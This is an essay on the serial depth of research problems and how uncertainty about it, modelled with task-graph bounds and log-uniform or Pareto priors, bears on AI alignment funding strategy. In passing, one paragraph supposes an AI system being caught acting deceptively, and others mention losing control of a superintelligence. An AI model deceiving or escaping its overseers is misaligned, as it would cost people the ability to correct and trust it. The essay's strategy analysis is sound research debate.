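# Uncertainty about the serial depth of hard research problems, and how it changes strategy

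## What serial depth is, and why it matters when there is a deadline

The serial depth of a research problem is the number of steps in its longest chain of research in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding researchers can speed up parallel work, but it doesn't by itself speed up a chain, because each step has to wait for the previous result. A problem with a long chain therefore takes a long time even when money and talent are plentiful. If a solution is useful only before a certain date, serial depth may determine whether anyone reaches it in time.

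Engineers and programmers ran into this limit before people who study research did. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book about why software projects run late, Brooks argued that the number of months a project takes depends on its sequential constraints, while the number of independent subtasks limits how many people can usefully work on it. His example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

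Most of the recent argument about serial depth concerns AI alignment, which means trying to get AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Many people in that field expect that within years or decades, AI will be powerful enough for an unsolved alignment problem to be a disaster. They disagree about whether the hardest part needs five years of consecutive thought or fifty. Most of the data on serial depth comes from mathematics, because mathematicians write down which results depend on which others.

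### The task graph and its bounds

To make the idea exact, draw every task in a project as a point, and draw an arrow from task A to task B whenever B needs the result of A. The arrows never form a loop, since no task can wait for itself. Computer scientists call such a drawing a task graph. The total work is the sum of all the tasks, in person-years. The serial depth is the number of tasks in the longest chain of arrows, and the serial time is the calendar time that chain takes: the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step. Programmers have their own names for these. The computer scientist Charles Leiserson calls total work "work" and serial time "span" in a short introduction to the theory, *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?*

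*Bounds on series-parallel slowdown* (Salamon and Galpin, 2009) defines depth as a number of tasks, separately from duration. The distinction matters when tasks differ a lot in length, because a chain of three slow tasks can take longer than a chain of ten quick ones. Serial time is the duration of the slowest chain, which sets the finishing date.

Write W for the total work, S for the serial time and P for the number of workers. The time T that the project takes has a floor and a ceiling:

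- T is at least the larger of W/P and S.
- T is at most S + (W − S)/P.

P workers do at most P person-years of work in a year, so a job of W person-years takes at least W/P years. It also takes at least as long as the chain, because even an unlimited team has to wait for each step to finish before starting the next.

The ceiling comes from a result that Ronald Graham published in 1969. *Bounding the Response Time of DAG Tasks Using Long Paths* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2022) restates and refines it. The result holds for any team in which nobody sits idle while a task is ready to start. The proof traces a chain of tasks back from the last one to finish, at each step choosing the prerequisite that finished latest, until it reaches the beginning. At every moment, either somebody is working on that chain or all P workers are busy on other tasks, because a free worker would have started the chain's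 next task. Work on the chain takes at most S. The remaining time lasts only until P busy workers have finished the other tasks, and the total is largest when the chain is the slowest one in the graph.

Suppose a problem consists of 100 tasks of one year each, and the longest chain has 8 of them.

| Workers | At least (years) | At most (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 17.2 |
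| 20 | 8 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 8 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 8 | 8.9 |

Going from one worker to ten saves more than 80 years. Going from 50 to 100 saves less than two years, and no number of workers can finish the work in less than 8 years.

The gap between floor and ceiling depends on the shape of the graph and the order in which people take up tasks. He and colleagues give an example with two workers and six tasks that total 10 units of work, where the slowest chain takes 6 units. The ceiling is 8 units, but one order takes 7 and a better one takes 6. The ceiling is too pessimistic here because one task outside the chain is 3 units long, and two workers cannot share it.

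Good planning has limited value, though. In an MIT lecture, *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, Chen (2025) proves that a team which never idles takes at most twice as long as a team with the best possible schedule. If nobody knows a problem's serial time within a factor of ten, a factor of two from scheduling matters little. These bounds also leave out coordination overhead, which makes N researchers less than N times as productive as one (the parallelization penalty).

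### Amdahl's law

Programmers more often quote a simpler limit, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Suppose a fraction s of a job cannot be split and the rest splits perfectly. On P processors the job takes sW + (1 − s)W/P, so the speed-up over a single processor is 1/(s + (1 − s)/P). However large P is, the speed-up stays below 1/s, so if half of a job cannot be split, the job never runs more than twice as fast.

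Leiserson shows that Amdahl's law is a special case of the bounds above. The unsplittable part, sW, is a chain, so S is at least sW, and no team can speed up the work by more than a factor of W/S. Putting S = sW into Graham's ceiling gives Amdahl's formula exactly. For the problem with 100 tasks, the limit W/S is 100/8, or 12.5.

People can easily misjudge the unsplittable fraction. Leiserson's example is a graph of 18 equal tasks whose longest chain has 9, so no number of processors can speed it up by more than a factor of 2, though Leiserson admits that by eye it looks like more. Gunther (2011), in *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds*, took the same graph and counted a task as serial only if no other task could run alongside it. Four tasks qualify, and Amdahl's law with s = 4/18 gives a limit of 4.5, more than double the real one. The other five tasks on the chain can run alongside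 tasks outside it, but they still have to be done in sequence. Someone who sees hundreds of people in a research field working usefully on different things could make the same mistake and conclude that the field has no long chain.

### What research adds

A factory manager can usually draw the graph before work begins. A researcher can't, and this changes what depth means.

People can divide up even very abstract work when they know its task graph. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes how Terence Tao and collaborators checked a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in combinatorics. They used Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and drew up a "blueprint", a task graph of the statements in the proof. Contributors, some of them not experts, could then take on single lemmas (the smaller results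 that a proof rests on) without keeping the whole argument in mind. But the proof's discoverers had already worked through its chain of dependent steps before the blueprint existed.

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what happens without a proof to copy from. The AI system is given a formal statement of a problem, guesses a blueprint, and tries to prove all its lemmas at the same time. When some of them fail, because they are false or too hard to prove in one go, the system redraws the blueprint around the failures and tries again. On 672 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, the system solved 200 with its first blueprint and had solved 508 after up to sixteen redrawings. With a proof sketch in ordinary language to start from, and up to four attempts, it solved 597.

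Each redrawing has to wait for the previous round's failures, so the rounds form a chain of their own, which doesn't appear in the finished proof. These are exam problems with short known solutions; open problems presumably need more redrawing.

Dead ends add serial depth only when a team has to fail at one approach to see what to try next. If ten teams try ten approaches at once and nine fail, the failures use labour but add no calendar time. Outsiders can rarely tell which is happening in a field, and the people working in it may not know either.

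Depth in steps also differs from depth in years. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, is probably the largest graph of real mathematics that anyone has measured in detail. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts 308,129 definitions, theorems and other declarations in it, and the graph of which declaration uses which is only 84 layers deep. The graph of the library's 7,563 files is deeper, at 153 layers (the paper also gives a longest path of 161 files), so the way people grouped declarations into files has added depth that the logic does not require. The paper gives the file graph a parallelism ratio of 22.4, which measures how far computers can share the work of compiling the library.

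Mathlib is only 84 layers deep, though the mathematics in it took centuries to develop. We can't infer the subject's age from the number of layers, because a layer may be trivial or may be an idea that took a generation to find, and the compiler itself inserts about three quarters of the dependencies.

The serial time in years is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, which is also uncertain. If the best guess is 8 steps of one year each, and both numbers could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the serial time could be anywhere from under a year to 72 years. Delays also add up along a chain. Brooks pointed out that when many tasks follow end to end, the chance that all of them go well becomes tiny. With 8 steps that each have an 80% chance of going well, it is about 17%.

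Institutions can lengthen a chain further by adding dependencies of their own. If a field finishes everything at one stage before it begins the next, its quick branches wait for its slow ones. Salamon and Galpin prove that this rule can multiply the time by up to the ratio of the longest task to the shortest. Speeding up each step is a separate matter from adding people. For instance, an AI experiment consists partly of computations that wait for earlier ones, and Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that faster chips would shorten the experiment where more chips would not.

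### The deadline and the two distributions

Suppose now that a solution is worth having only if it exists by some date. If that date is D years away and researchers begin w years from now, they succeed only if w + S is no larger than D. They also need enough labour, which a sponsor can buy, but no amount of money will recover years in which the chain made no progress. Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, listed serial depth in this sense among the reasons to start some research early.

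Nobody knows the deadline D or the serial time S, so a planner needs a probability distribution for each. The chance of success is the probability that S plus any delay in starting is less than D.

People often confuse the two distributions. A forecast that dangerously powerful AI is thirty years away is about D, and by itself is not evidence about how long alignment takes. "This could take decades" is good news if it refers to the deadline and bad news if it refers to the chain. D and S can also be correlated. If AI systems speed up research in general, they may both bring the deadline closer and shorten the chain, so a planner who treats D and S as independent will get the odds wrong.

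How wide each distribution is matters as much as where its middle lies. A tight distribution puts nearly all its probability near one value, and a wide one spreads it over a factor of ten or more. As a small case, imagine two problems, each with five equally likely serial times:

- Tight: 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 years.
- Wide: 2, 5, 10, 30 or 80 years.

Both problems have a median serial time of 10 years. If the deadline is 6 years away, researchers who start now have no chance of solving the tight problem in time and a 40% chance of solving the wide one. With 15 years, they are certain to solve the tight problem and have a 60% chance with the wide one. Even with 40 years, their chance with the wide one is only 80%. If all three deadlines are equally likely, and independent of the serial time, the overall chance of success is 67% for the tight problem and 60% for the wide one.

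A problem can have a significant probability of large depth even if its median depth is modest. The wide problem above has a median of 10 years and a 20% chance of taking more than 50. Reporting only the median leaves out the case in which no amount of late hiring can help. The average is 25 years because the one very long case pulls it up.

The same pattern appears in a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to each doubling. There are seven doublings between 1 and 128 years, so each has a probability of one seventh. The median is then about 11 years, and the chance of more than 50 years is about 19%. Two people can agree that a problem will probably take about a decade and still disagree widely about the chance that it takes much longer.

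### Urgent and patient investment

A sponsor who faces these two distributions has to divide money between urgent and patient investment. Urgent investment funds work that produces useful results soon, so it matters most if the deadline is near. An example is hiring many people at once to apply and test existing methods. Patient investment funds work that produces useful results late, so it is worth little if the deadline comes first.

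The word "patient" can describe two very different policies whose benefits both come late. One is to save, by putting money in a fund or by training people and building institutions, so that more labour is available later. The other is to start slow research now, because it involves a long chain of steps that will take decades whoever works on it. Saving reduces what is spent on research today, while starting slow research early increases it, on projects that may produce no results for many years.

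Which policy makes sense depends on whether labour or serial time is the tighter limit. In the earlier problem, with 100 one-year tasks and a longest chain of 8, a donor who can pay for 60 person-years cannot finish the job by spending the money today. If the money doubles over ten years of saving and salaries stay the same, it pays for 120 person-years. With a deadline 30 years from today, that is enough to employ six workers for the remaining 20 years. They need somewhere between 16.7 and 23.3 years, so saving gives the donor a fair chance of finishing in time.

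If the deadline is 15 years away, the same ten years of saving leave only five years for a chain that takes eight, so the donor fails however much the fund has grown. The donor can succeed only by starting the chain within the next seven years and finding the missing 40 person-years of labour along the way.

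## The view that time, not labour, is the scarce resource

Some people who work on AI alignment believe their field is in the position of that last donor, with money and talent that will arrive too late for the chain. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the best-known statement of this view in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was answering some AI researchers who defend their work by saying that it makes AI systems more capable but advances alignment by more, so it does good on balance. Soares thinks most such work does more harm than good, because it gains labour at the expense of calendar time, and the field will run short of time first.

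### Soares's toy model

Suppose that aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can) takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 split into four 25-year pieces, and nobody can finish any of them sooner.

The four long pieces take 25 years in total, not 100, because nothing in the model makes one wait for another and four people can work on them side by side. In the notation used earlier, the total work W is 1,000 person-years and the serial time S is 25 years, so no team can go more than 40 times as fast as one person. Forty people are enough to reach that limit. Four take the long pieces, and the other 36 each finish five short ones in 25 years. With 184 people, 180 of them finish the short pieces in five years and then wait 20 more for the other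 four.

Now suppose the deadline is 26 years away, one year more than the long pieces need, and a project brings AGI two years closer but gets all 900 person-years of short pieces done. The long pieces still take 25 years and the deadline is now 24 years away, so the field fails, where 40 people could have succeeded without the project. If the alignment progress consists only of short pieces, the trade is bad whether the project produces two units of it per unit of capabilities or two hundred.

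Soares also gives a less optimistic version of the parallel part, in which 1,800 people work for ten years and 10% of them do the job correctly half the time. That means paying for 18,000 person-years of work to get 900 person-years of progress. Soares doesn't apply the same discount to the long pieces. If the person on a 25-year piece also worked correctly only half the time, the piece would take 50 years.

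Soares's clearest example of parallel work is studying an artificial mind much as a psychologist studies a person, because many people could do it at once. His clearest example of serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. Most alignment research falls somewhere between, and his rule of thumb is that work is more parallel the closer it stays to the observed behaviour of present systems. A commenter on the post suggested talking about "more" and "less" parallel work instead, since a five-year piece of work can't be divided either. That seems right, and it matters when the deadline is near, because if AGI is four years away, nobody will finish even a five-year piece in time.

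Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, makes a similar case against leaving alignment until powerful AI is nearly here. By then there will probably be many more researchers, and they will know more about the systems they have to align. But however many people the field hires, concepts take years to work out and more years to spread, tools need building and debugging, and new recruits need training. A researcher who sees an AI system being deceptive may still not know how to fix it, or may find that the only fix is to start again with a different design. Byrnes compares bringing powerful AI forward by some number of years to having every alignment researcher hibernate for that long.

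### An earlier version, about economic growth

The idea is older than Soares's model. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, gave "total serial research depth" as the most likely reason nobody would build a friendly AI (one whose goals are good for people) in time. He expected unfriendly AI to need less depth, because its builders can cobble together many pieces and make up for missing insight with computing power. Economic growth would then help unfriendly AI more than friendly AI, so he preferred a slower-growing world in which the deadline fell in 2055 instead of 2035.

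Grace (2013), in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, answered that growth has the opposite effect on serial work. If the population stays the same, growth means that each person gets more done in a working life, so work that would have passed through several people can stay with one. On this account, the steps get shorter along with the deadline. If everything goes 10% faster, a 25-year chain takes 22.7 years and a 26-year deadline arrives in 23.6, so the field still finishes in time. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds only if growth speeds up building AI more than it speeds up thinking about AI. This extra premise may well be true, since it is easier to buy computers than insight.

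Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted the whole argument. In the comments he listed five claims that must all hold for growth to do serious harm in this way, including that serial depth is the main difficulty. He gave each claim at most a 50% chance, and all five together less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into a long list, and that critics who do this give less than 50% to things that deserve 90%. If the five claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 3% when each has a 50% chance and 59% when each has a 90% chance. Much of the dispute was therefore about the probability of each claim, and neither of them had a measurement of serial depth to settle it.

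Wei Dai, in the same thread, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a chain of serial steps. Suppose friendly AI takes 2,000 units of work and gets one a year, while unfriendly AI takes 1,000 and gets ten. If neither effort grows, the world has 100 years to change that ratio. If both grow by 5% a year, it has about 35. Time is valuable in this example because something might happen to change the ratio, which would be true even if alignment work could be divided perfectly among people working in parallel.

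### Why a piece might take decades

Soares doubts that anyone arrives at something like Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without withdrawing for several years to rebuild the concepts. To explain why progress can take decades, Soares adds that technical fields often grow up around subtly wrong concepts. The people who built the field are too used to those concepts to replace them, and newcomers can't replace them until they have learned enough of them to see the flaws. Replacing the concepts therefore has to wait for a new generation of people who are both trained and young. Soares sees this pattern in the history of analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics.

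A field that needs three such rounds won't finish them in five years, however large it is. Soares calls even 25 years optimistic. Three rounds in 25 years allows about eight years for each, roughly the time between starting a doctorate and leading one's own research.

Some of this evidence is about how long a field takes to accept an idea after somebody has discovered it. Soares quotes Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, which describes acceptance. Byrnes distinguishes discovery from acceptance, and cites evolution and plate tectonics as ideas that spread only as a new generation replaced the holdouts. If one team at one AI company can use a solution without persuading anybody else, only the time to discovery counts towards the serial time required, but if rival companies and governments must also accept it, the years spent persuading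 them count in full.

A commenter on Soares's post objected that all its examples come from mathematics and theory, which are "almost uniquely serial among human activities", and pointed to how fast engineering moves in wartime. Another reader answered this kind of example by listing big programmes that people tend to forget because they failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American National Aero-Space Plane.

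The main reply was that the choice of examples is no coincidence. Nobody yet knows what solving alignment would involve even in principle, so it isn't an engineering problem. Such problems tend to pass from philosophy to mathematics and only then to engineering, when many engineers can work in parallel. If that's right, the toy model is too optimistic. It runs the short and long pieces in parallel, but engineers who have to wait for a framework can't start until year 25. The minimum is then 30 years, so a 26-year deadline couldn't have been met even if nobody had given up two of those years.

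### Researchers who don't stack

Soares also argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled people doesn't get the job done in about a quarter of the time. Yudkowsky, Christiano, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy each follow their own programme, and Soares thinks the arrival of one does little to speed up the others. Support staff and a like-minded partner might double a leader's speed. Soares has tried several ways of getting people who can lead research to lead it in the same direction, and they all failed. Soares's explanation is that the space of possible approaches is huge and people need an intuition to guide them through it, so a new person with a promising intuition nearly always has a different one.

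If every direction would succeed after exactly 30 years of study, the solution would arrive 30 years after the first person started, whether one person or fifty worked on the problem.

Several commenters replied that scattering makes sense when nobody knows where the solution is. It also saves time if the directions differ in length, because the field needs only the quickest. One commenter replaced the fixed 30 years with a constant hazard rate (the chance per year of solving a problem that is still unsolved) of one in 30. The average wait for a single direction is still 30 years, but with n independent directions the average wait for the first success is 30/n years, the same as if everyone had stacked. Another commenter granted that Soares's point still holds if every direction needs some minimum time. In the last column below, each direction takes at least 20 years and then has a hazard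 rate of one in ten.

| Independent directions | Exactly 30 years each | Hazard rate of 1 in 30 | 20 years, then 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 22 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| 30 | 30 | 1 | 20.3 |

The figures are average years until the first direction succeeds. Soares accepts that real directions differ in length and that new people save some time, so the disagreement is over how much of the 30 years can't be shortened. The middle column is surely too hopeful, since it assumes that a new researcher is as likely to solve the problem in the first year as in the twentieth. It also assumes that the directions are independent. If they all depend on the same missing concept, pursuing thirty is no faster than pursuing one, and Soares suspects that the workable directions may not be visible to the first generation.

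Publishing incentives may also explain the lack of stacking. In most academic fields, referees reject papers that reinvent known concepts. A few commenters thought that the online forums where much alignment research appears reward reinvention instead. To the extent that incentives are the cause, the lack of stacking is weak evidence about depth, and a funder could help address it.

### Three hundred years without a test

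The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental work). The page argues that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough, but that three hundred years of theory would very likely produce a wrong answer if nobody could experiment and see what happens when an AI gets radically smarter. Its example is astronomy. Scholars believed that the Sun circled the Earth, and most of them rejected Copernicus, until Galileo's telescope showed moons circling Jupiter. Scientists normally reach the truth by using observations to correct their mistakes, but a mistake with a superintelligence could kill everyone before anyone could correct it.

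This argument is about missing feedback and doesn't depend on depth. Extra years help with a long chain of steps because they raise the chance of reaching the end, but they help much less when the decisive test can't happen before the deadline because running it is what brings on the disaster. Even a quite shallow problem could be one that nobody survives getting wrong the first time. The two claims do overlap, because each retry has to wait for the previous failure, so some of the hundred years would be serial time.

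How much feedback is missing depends on what researchers can learn from weaker systems. One commenter found Soares's post persuasive if success requires a complete theory of alignment, but thought a rough craft might be enough. Researchers would start with methods that work on present systems, and use those systems to help improve the methods before anyone built the next ones. This works only if capabilities rise slowly enough for the methods to stay ahead, and the commenter expected at least a few years between an AI with the ability of a village idiot and one with that of the mathematician John von Neumann. *If Anyone Builds It* says the vital evidence comes only from seeing an AI become radically smarter, several times over.

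Another commenter started from the same premise, that people reason badly without feedback from reality, and concluded that the field will have to experiment. Experiments with stronger systems are often the same work that Soares wants to stop, so accepting the argument from feedback doesn't commit anyone to Soares's policy.

### Where the two kinds of work get tangled

The trade in the toy model is fatal only if capability work brings the deadline closer. A commenter asked Soares whether building AGI also has a serial part. If it does, and that part takes the full 26 years, then parallel work on capabilities doesn't move the deadline and the trade does no harm. The commenter guessed that Soares would see few serial years left on that side, much as Yudkowsky had assumed in 2013. Soares distinguishes between projects. He thinks a mainstream result matters less, because somebody else would probably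 have found it within months or a few years, while an unusual idea is less likely to bring AGI closer but could bring it a lot closer. Provided the researchers don't publish the dangerous parts, he is still more favourable to theoretical work on agents that might also advance capabilities, because its gains for alignment are serial.

Some of the serial steps in alignment research may need better AI. A commenter who strongly agreed with Byrnes still pointed out that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years, alignment research would at some point have stopped too. The most important years might then be those between having a system worth studying and losing control of it. A critic commenting on Soares's post argued roughly this, and estimated that each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence is worth 0.5 to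 1% of the value of the future. Someone replied that this interval is probably negative, because people will build a superintelligence before they understand what it's made of. If the critic is right, an extra year late in the process is worth more than an extra year now, and Soares's model can't represent that because every year counts the same in it.

Another commenter says Soares's advice assumes that someone knows in advance which work is serial, whereas much work that turned out to be part of the bottleneck looked parallel beforehand. The advice also assumes that institutions will put enough people on the parallel work for it to finish in time. Where those assumptions fail, the case for favouring serial-looking work gets weaker. In the toy model, suppose that nobody can choose the right four long pieces until a hundred people have spent five years on short ones. Labour is then scarce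 at the start of the chain, because a field with only twenty people needs 25 years to make the choice, and hiring eighty more would save twenty years of serial time.

### If 25 years becomes a range

Soares assumes that the long pieces take exactly 25 years. Nobody believes that figure is accurate to the year, and Soares says that the real research landscape is more complex. If the serial time is uncertain, losing two years out of 26 lowers the chance of finishing in time only by the probability that the serial time falls between 24 and 26 years.

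| Serial time of the long pieces | Chance of finishing in 26 years | Chance of finishing in 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 25 years | 100% | 0% |
| Anywhere from 20 to 30 years, equally likely | 60% | 40% |
| Log-uniform from 5 to 125 years | 51% | 49% |

Losing time makes failure certain in the first row, but lowers the chance of success by only about 2.5 percentage points in the last. Losing time still never helps, and it does more harm when the deadline is closer. With the same log-uniform distribution and a deadline 8 years away, losing two years cuts the chance of success from about 15% to about 6%.

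The parallel work the field gets in exchange now has some value too. Let q be the chance that the short pieces would be finished by the deadline anyway, and suppose it is independent of the chain's length. If the field refuses the trade, its chance of success is q times the figure in the middle column. If it accepts, its chance is the figure in the right-hand column, because the short pieces are then certain to be done. If the chain takes exactly 25 years, accepting is never better. With the range from 20 to 30 years, accepting is better if q is below 67%, and with the log-uniform distribution, if q is below about 95%. Someone with a wide distribution over depth could therefore reasonably take a trade that Soares calls a death sentence. With the 8-year deadline, though, q would have to be below 39%.

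A range can also make the outlook worse. The table assumes that all four long pieces take equally long. In Soares's version, the minimum is the same for four pieces as for one, but if each piece has its own independent serial time, the field has to wait for the slowest. With the log-uniform distribution, the chance that all four finish within 26 years is about 7%.

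## Two views of the distribution: spread over orders of magnitude, or solved soon or never

The last table used a range of 5 to 125 years as an example, and a different distribution would have given different odds. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing about how to prioritise research, uses a log-uniform distribution over effort. John Wentworth, in a 2022 argument with the researcher Ege Erdil, put nearly all of the probability at the two extremes, so that people find what they are looking for either almost at once or never. A field given fifty extra years has a good chance of benefiting from them under the log-uniform distribution and very little chance under Wentworth's.

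### Log-uniform difficulty and logarithmic returns

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts from questions such as how hard it is to build an economical fusion reactor or settle the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). Nobody knows what either would cost, even to within a factor of ten, whereas anyone can roughly estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop.

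Cotton-Barratt's model gives each problem a difficulty D, measured in resources. Spending D solves the problem completely, and spending less achieves nothing. Not knowing D's order of magnitude means, roughly, that no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing D. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, such a distribution can't have a tall, narrow peak and will probably be fairly smooth. Cotton-Barratt therefore approximates it with a log-uniform distribution, which is a flat box on that scale.

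The formula follows from the width of the box. If D lies between a and b, the box runs from ln a to ln b, so its width is ln(b/a). Its area has to be 1, which makes its height 1/ln(b/a). Effort x covers the part from ln a to ln x, and therefore:

Chance of success by effort x = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

Doubling effort from x to 2x adds ln 2 / ln(b/a) to the probability of success whatever the value of x, which is what "logarithmic returns" means. One more unit of effort at x adds about 1/(x ln(b/a)), so the hundredth unit adds about a tenth as much as the tenth.

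As an example, let a team of fixed size work on a problem that needs between 1 and 1,000 years. Each doubling of the time spent then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, and each factor of ten adds a third. (This range is slightly too narrow for the 30% condition, which would need an upper end of about 2,150 years.)

If the team has worked for z years without success, the part of the distribution below z is ruled out and the rest is scaled up to total 1, so the chance of success in the next t years is ln(1 + t/z) / ln(b/z). After 10 years without success, the chance of success in the next 10 is about 15%. After 100 years, it is about 4% for the next 10 and 30% for the next 100. The older problem is therefore less likely to be solved in the coming decade, but more likely to be solved before the time spent on it doubles.

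The upper end of the range matters a great deal. If the team thought the problem might take up to a million years, the chance in the second decade would be 6% instead of 15%. With the upper end fixed at 1,000 years, the hazard rate falls from 2.2% a year after 10 years to 0.3% a year after 368, then climbs above 1% by year 900. The climb is an artifact of assuming that the problem will be solved by year 1,000.

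A Pareto distribution has no upper bound. It results from assuming no knowledge of the scale and then learning that z units of effort have failed. The chance that the next unit succeeds is then α/z, which is again inversely proportional to the effort already spent, and α sets how quickly the tail thins out. The chance of still having no solution after t more units is (z/(z + t)) to the power α. Cotton-Barratt prefers the box mainly because people find it easier to name an upper bound than to choose α. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had used a Pareto distribution for the time until researchers would know how far off AGI is. *New Paper*, a notice about their work from MIRI, Soares's institute, adds that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would.

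### What the log-uniform model leaves out

A flat box can't be exactly right, and Cotton-Barratt describes several cases in which it is badly wrong. If a project combines an unknown puzzle with 1,000 units of routine work, its difficulty can't be below 1,000 and may well be just above it. If somebody already knows a slow method that takes 100,000 units, the only uncertainty is whether a quicker one exists, and much of the probability is at 100,000. People can also often see that success isn't imminent. For example, the formula gives a small chance that spending another $100 today will deliver fusion today, but nobody thinks it will.

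The model also assumes that the problem can be solved, as Cotton-Barratt confirmed when a commenter asked how long one should practise before a spell from *Harry Potter* works. If the chance that a solution exists is p, the value of working on the problem is p times what it would otherwise be. The fixed threshold is also a simplification, since some researchers are better or luckier than others, but Cotton-Barratt expects this to make little difference.

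The biggest limitation here is that D is total effort, and the original argument doesn't cover serial depth. Suppose a problem's difficulty is log-uniform from 1 to 1,000 person-years and people can divide all of the work. A hundred researchers do 100 person-years of work in a year, so they have a 67% chance of solving the problem within a year. If the same range instead describes the serial time in years, they have no chance within the first year and a 33% chance within ten.

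The distribution may also be narrower for serial time than for effort. If the longest chain is always a tenth of the total work, serial time is just as uncertain as total work. But if the chain grows with the square root of the total work, a thousandfold range in work becomes a thirtyfold range in time. The formula still holds, with x in years, if one applies the argument from ignorance directly to serial time, but people are less ignorant about serial time. For example, newcomers to a difficult field need years of training, which rules out the shortest times for any problem that has to wait for them.

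### Whole fields

In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that a field with many separate problems should show logarithmic returns in retrospect. Suppose the problems' difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to how useful the solutions are. If researchers take the easiest problems first, each factor of ten in difficulty yields about the same benefit as the one before and takes about ten times as much work.

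Real researchers don't know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also used a spreadsheet to model the opposite extreme, in which researchers work on all the unsolved problems at once. The spreadsheet had 100 equally useful problems, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were logarithmic, a unit of effort would be worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. In the spreadsheet it was worth about a quarter as much. The fit gets worse as the field runs out of problems. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the value of a unit of effort fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 for logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

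Cotton-Barratt excludes fields in which one discovery matters far more than all the others. Soares and Yudkowsky think alignment is such a field. If they're right, steady progress on its smaller problems is weak evidence about when someone will solve the most important one.

### Wentworth's argument that people notice problems soon or never

Wentworth's example was the best-rated new portable air conditioner in an Amazon search. Its single hose blows hot air out of the window, so outdoor air leaks into the house to replace it. Customers feel the cool air in front of the machine but don't connect the machine with the warm air in the other rooms, and they gave it 4.7 stars out of 5. Wentworth concluded that people fix the problems they can see, and that giving them more time to look makes little difference.

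Wentworth meant this as an argument about AI. Many people hope AI will improve slowly enough for developers to see what goes wrong and correct it. Wentworth thinks slow progress helps little, because the dangerous flaws are the ones nobody would see.

Erdil objected that 50 years of trying things out should catch many more problems than six months would. Wentworth replied that people notice nearly everything they will ever notice within the six months, and on reflection he shortened that to minutes. He argued that noticing a problem depends on having the mental tools to ask the right question, and that most people stop acquiring such tools once they leave school.

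In the same discussion, Wentworth gave a toy model whose numbers were not meant to be realistic. A group can find 80% of the problems in a system and will never find the other 20%. It finds half of the findable problems in the first week, another quarter in the next two weeks, another eighth in the next four, and so on. The share of findable problems still undiscovered after t weeks is therefore 1/(1 + t).

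That is a Pareto curve with α = 1, so the findable problems in this model have the same long tail as in the model of extreme ignorance. Extra decades add so little because the group can never find 20% of the problems. After six months it has found most of what it can, and it will never find 87% of the rest. It finds only the other 13% over the next 49.5 years.

### The Jeffreys prior

Erdil answered with the Jeffreys prior, a standard way of expressing ignorance about a rate. A prior is the distribution one starts with before seeing any evidence, and the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a rule for choosing one that gives the same answer however one writes the unknown quantity. For an unknown chance of success per attempt, the Jeffreys prior is highest near 0 and near 1. It therefore favours very easy or very hard problems, but Erdil argued that it still leaves a substantial chance of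 late discoveries.

To see how much, suppose a problem has a constant but unknown hazard rate λ. The Jeffreys prior gives λ a density proportional to 1/√λ. The chance of T years without success is e^(−λT), so after T such years the density is proportional to e^(−λT)/√λ. Three results follow:

- The mean of the hazard rate is 1/(2T).
- The chance of still having no success after t further years is √(T/(T + t)). This equals one half when t = 3T, so the median further wait is 3T.
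- The mean further wait is infinite, because the chance of still waiting falls so slowly that the average has no limit.

Erdil wrote that the mean forecast for the wait is about 2T, but that figure is one divided by the mean rate, not the mean wait. Although very low rates are unlikely, the waits they imply are long enough to dominate the mean.

The slip doesn't undermine Erdil's argument. If nobody has noticed a problem after six months, the Jeffreys prior gives a 90% chance that somebody will notice it in the following 49.5 years, while Wentworth's toy model gives 13%.

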